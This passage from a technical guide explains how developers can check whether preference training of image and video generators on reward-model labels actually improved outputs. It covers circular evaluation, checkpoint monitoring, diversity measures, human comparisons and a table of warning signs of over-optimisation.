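Some of the difference may reflect what people like. To measure how much, the developer can pair candidates at random and compare how often people prefer the more saturated image with how often the reward model scores it higher. Judging the selected pairs again wouldn't show this, because selecting by score has already produced pairs that differ in saturation. With the correlations used earlier, 0.1 for people and 0.3 for the score, the rates would be 53% and 60%. Two hundred pairs are too few to distinguish those rates reliably,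 but a thousand should be enough.

If the score favors a trait clearly more than people do, the developer can choose pairs in which both outputs have similar values of that trait. This can't help with traits that nobody measured.

### Why the labelling score cannot certify the result

A rise in the labelling model's score shows that training worked as designed, but the score would also rise if the labels favoured a flaw. Liu and colleagues relabelled their pairs with VideoReward so that they could evaluate the results fairly with the same model. This is a reasonable way to compare training algorithms, since they all have the same objective, but it can't show that the videos are better. In their Flow-DPO experiment, VideoReward win rates rose while the VBench quality score fell.

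In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show how the choice of judge can change the conclusion. They studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. They trained with DPO on pairs made of the best and worst of 16 candidates, as ranked by each of nine reward models and by an ensemble that averaged the nine rankings. They also trained on randomly chosen pairs. The table gives results for the generator BrushNet on one benchmark.

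| Labels | HPSv2 | PickScore | HPSv3 | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 27.51 | 22.13 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| Random | 27.50 | 22.13 | 5.74 | 79.2 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 5.75 | 82.7 |
| Ensemble | 27.80 | 22.23 | 6.07 | 82.2 |

A developer who labelled with HPSv2 and checked with HPSv3 would conclude that training had gone well. The same check would show no gain from PickScore's labels. By GPT-4's ratings, PickScore's labels gave the larger gain, 3.3 points compared with 0.5 for HPSv2's. HPSv3 is not independent of HPSv2, because its training data includes part of HPSv2's. GPT-4's ratings are not human judgments, so the table doesn't prove that PickScore's labels were better.

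On a different generator, FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 rated HPSv2's labels higher, 84.7 against 84.2. Shen and colleagues attribute the reversal to HPSv2's preference for bright colour, which suits FLUX.1 Fill's plain pictures but not BrushNet's, which are already vivid.

Training on the random pairs, which serve as a control, changed GPT-4's rating by 0.2 points on BrushNet and 0.4 on FLUX.1 Fill, so the half-point gain from HPSv2's labels on BrushNet could be little more than noise.

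A second reward model trained on the same data as the first may expose some of its errors and miss others. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of the same name from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, trained it on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, and used each model in online reinforcement learning. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards saturated colour and hard contrast, while training with DiT-Reward sometimes led to muted colour and faces that didn't belong. Either model might expose the other's errors in colour. But both runs ended with stiff, front-facing subjects and invented detail, and these faults became visible at about the same stage of training, so a developer who relied on one model to check the other could have missed them.

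### Evaluating checkpoints

The same training runs show why one evaluation at the end isn't enough. Every 60 steps, Yang and colleagues generated images for 2,048 prompts and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate each one from 1 to 10. DiT-Reward's score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. The two sets of outside ratings also differed on HPSv3. Over 18 checkpoints, the generator trained on HPSv3 averaged 7.18 from GPT-5, below the original generator's 7.29, but 6.61 from Gemini, slightly above the original's 6.53.

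Some failures are easier to spot by looking at the generator's outputs than by checking scores. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and a held-out PickScore rose together at first, then PickScore stalled or fell. The generator had begun to add people to scenes that didn't call for them and to drift towards an anime style. Comparing outputs for the same fifty prompts at every checkpoint would probably reveal both changes early.

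A reward model that passed its tests before training may also become less reliable as the generator changes. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a generator by reinforcement learning on scores from a frozen copy of its own image-understanding component. The rank correlation between those scores and the average of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Rescoring a fixed set of test pairs couldn't have revealed this, because a frozen model always gives them the same scores. A developer who plans another round of labelling should therefore repeat the human audit on new samples.

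The same experiment shows that diversity needs its own measure. Training on the understanding component's scores left the images varied, at 0.91 of the original diversity, but lowered the GenEval score by 7.6 points. A different reward, based on how confidently the generator removed noise, cut diversity to 0.60 and barely changed GenEval. To measure diversity in a trained generator, the developer can make $m$ images for each prompt from different noise and average the distances between their features:

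$$V = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

Comparing the trained generator's $V$ with the original generator's shows whether the outputs have become more alike. Benchmarks are most useful when they cover skills that the labels didn't target, such as counting when the labels came from an aesthetic score. If a benchmark shares components with the labelling score, as VBench did in the VideoDPO experiments, the evaluation is again circular because it partly grades the generator on the same measures used to choose its training pairs.

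Averages can also hide that some images improve while others get worse. Ba and colleagues therefore report how often their images score higher than the original generator's on every scorer, and how often they score lower on every scorer. Their method beat the original on two scorers at once for 48% of images, but on all four for only 17%.

### Comparing outputs side by side

Human comparison is the most direct test. The developer generates outputs from the original model and several checkpoints, using the same prompts and starting noise, and shows them to people in random order. Asking about each quality separately helps, because one can improve while another gets worse. For example, *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) reports separate human judgments of text accuracy and visual quality after training on pairs labelled for legible text. The evaluation used only 30 prompts,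 too few to detect a small change.

Smaller improvements take more votes to detect. A developer needs about 1,000 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54.5%, the figure for CaPO's version of SDXL. Votes on the same prompt are not fully independent, so it's better to add prompts than raters.

The few studies that report both reward-model and human win rates show large gaps between them. In the CaPO experiments, MPS and VILA were used both to label the training pairs and to compute win rates. For SDXL, their win rates exceeded the human figure by 7 and 25 percentage points, respectively. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the gaps were about 6 and 16 points.

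The gap can be even wider when a test targets a known weakness. Li and colleagues' raters almost always preferred the original video edits to versions with suppressed or false motion, but VideoReward's overall score agreed with the majority of raters only 53% of the time. Ba and colleagues instead found a higher win rate from humans (76%) than from the scorers (48%), but an image had to win on both scorers to count towards the 48%.

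### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises steadily with saturation, blur or stillness | The reward model favours that trait | Change the reward model, or pair outputs with similar values of the trait |
| Many candidates have the same score | The score is too coarse | Use the probabilities behind written ratings, or break ties with another scorer |
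| People agree with labels only when margins are large | Small margins are mostly noise | Give those pairs less weight, or replace them with new prompts |
| Agreement falls at the largest margins | The reward model overrates a rare defect | Inspect the top-scoring outputs, add a check for the defect, or draw fewer candidates |
| Positives and negatives differ strongly in a trait that people care little about | Selection has amplified a bias | Rebuild the pairs before training |
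| Random labels give nearly the same improvement | The gain comes from the images or from chance | Test the labels again before relying on them |
| The labelling score rises while outside scores fall | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then train with a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps |
| Prompt match improves while optical flow falls | The labels favour still clips | Add a tested motion score, or use pairs with matched motion |
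| Unrequested people or one art style keep appearing | The reward model favours that content | Remove such positives and check the reward model on plain scenes |
| Different noise gives nearly identical outputs | Training has reduced diversity | Stop earlier, and compare the diversity of positives and negatives |
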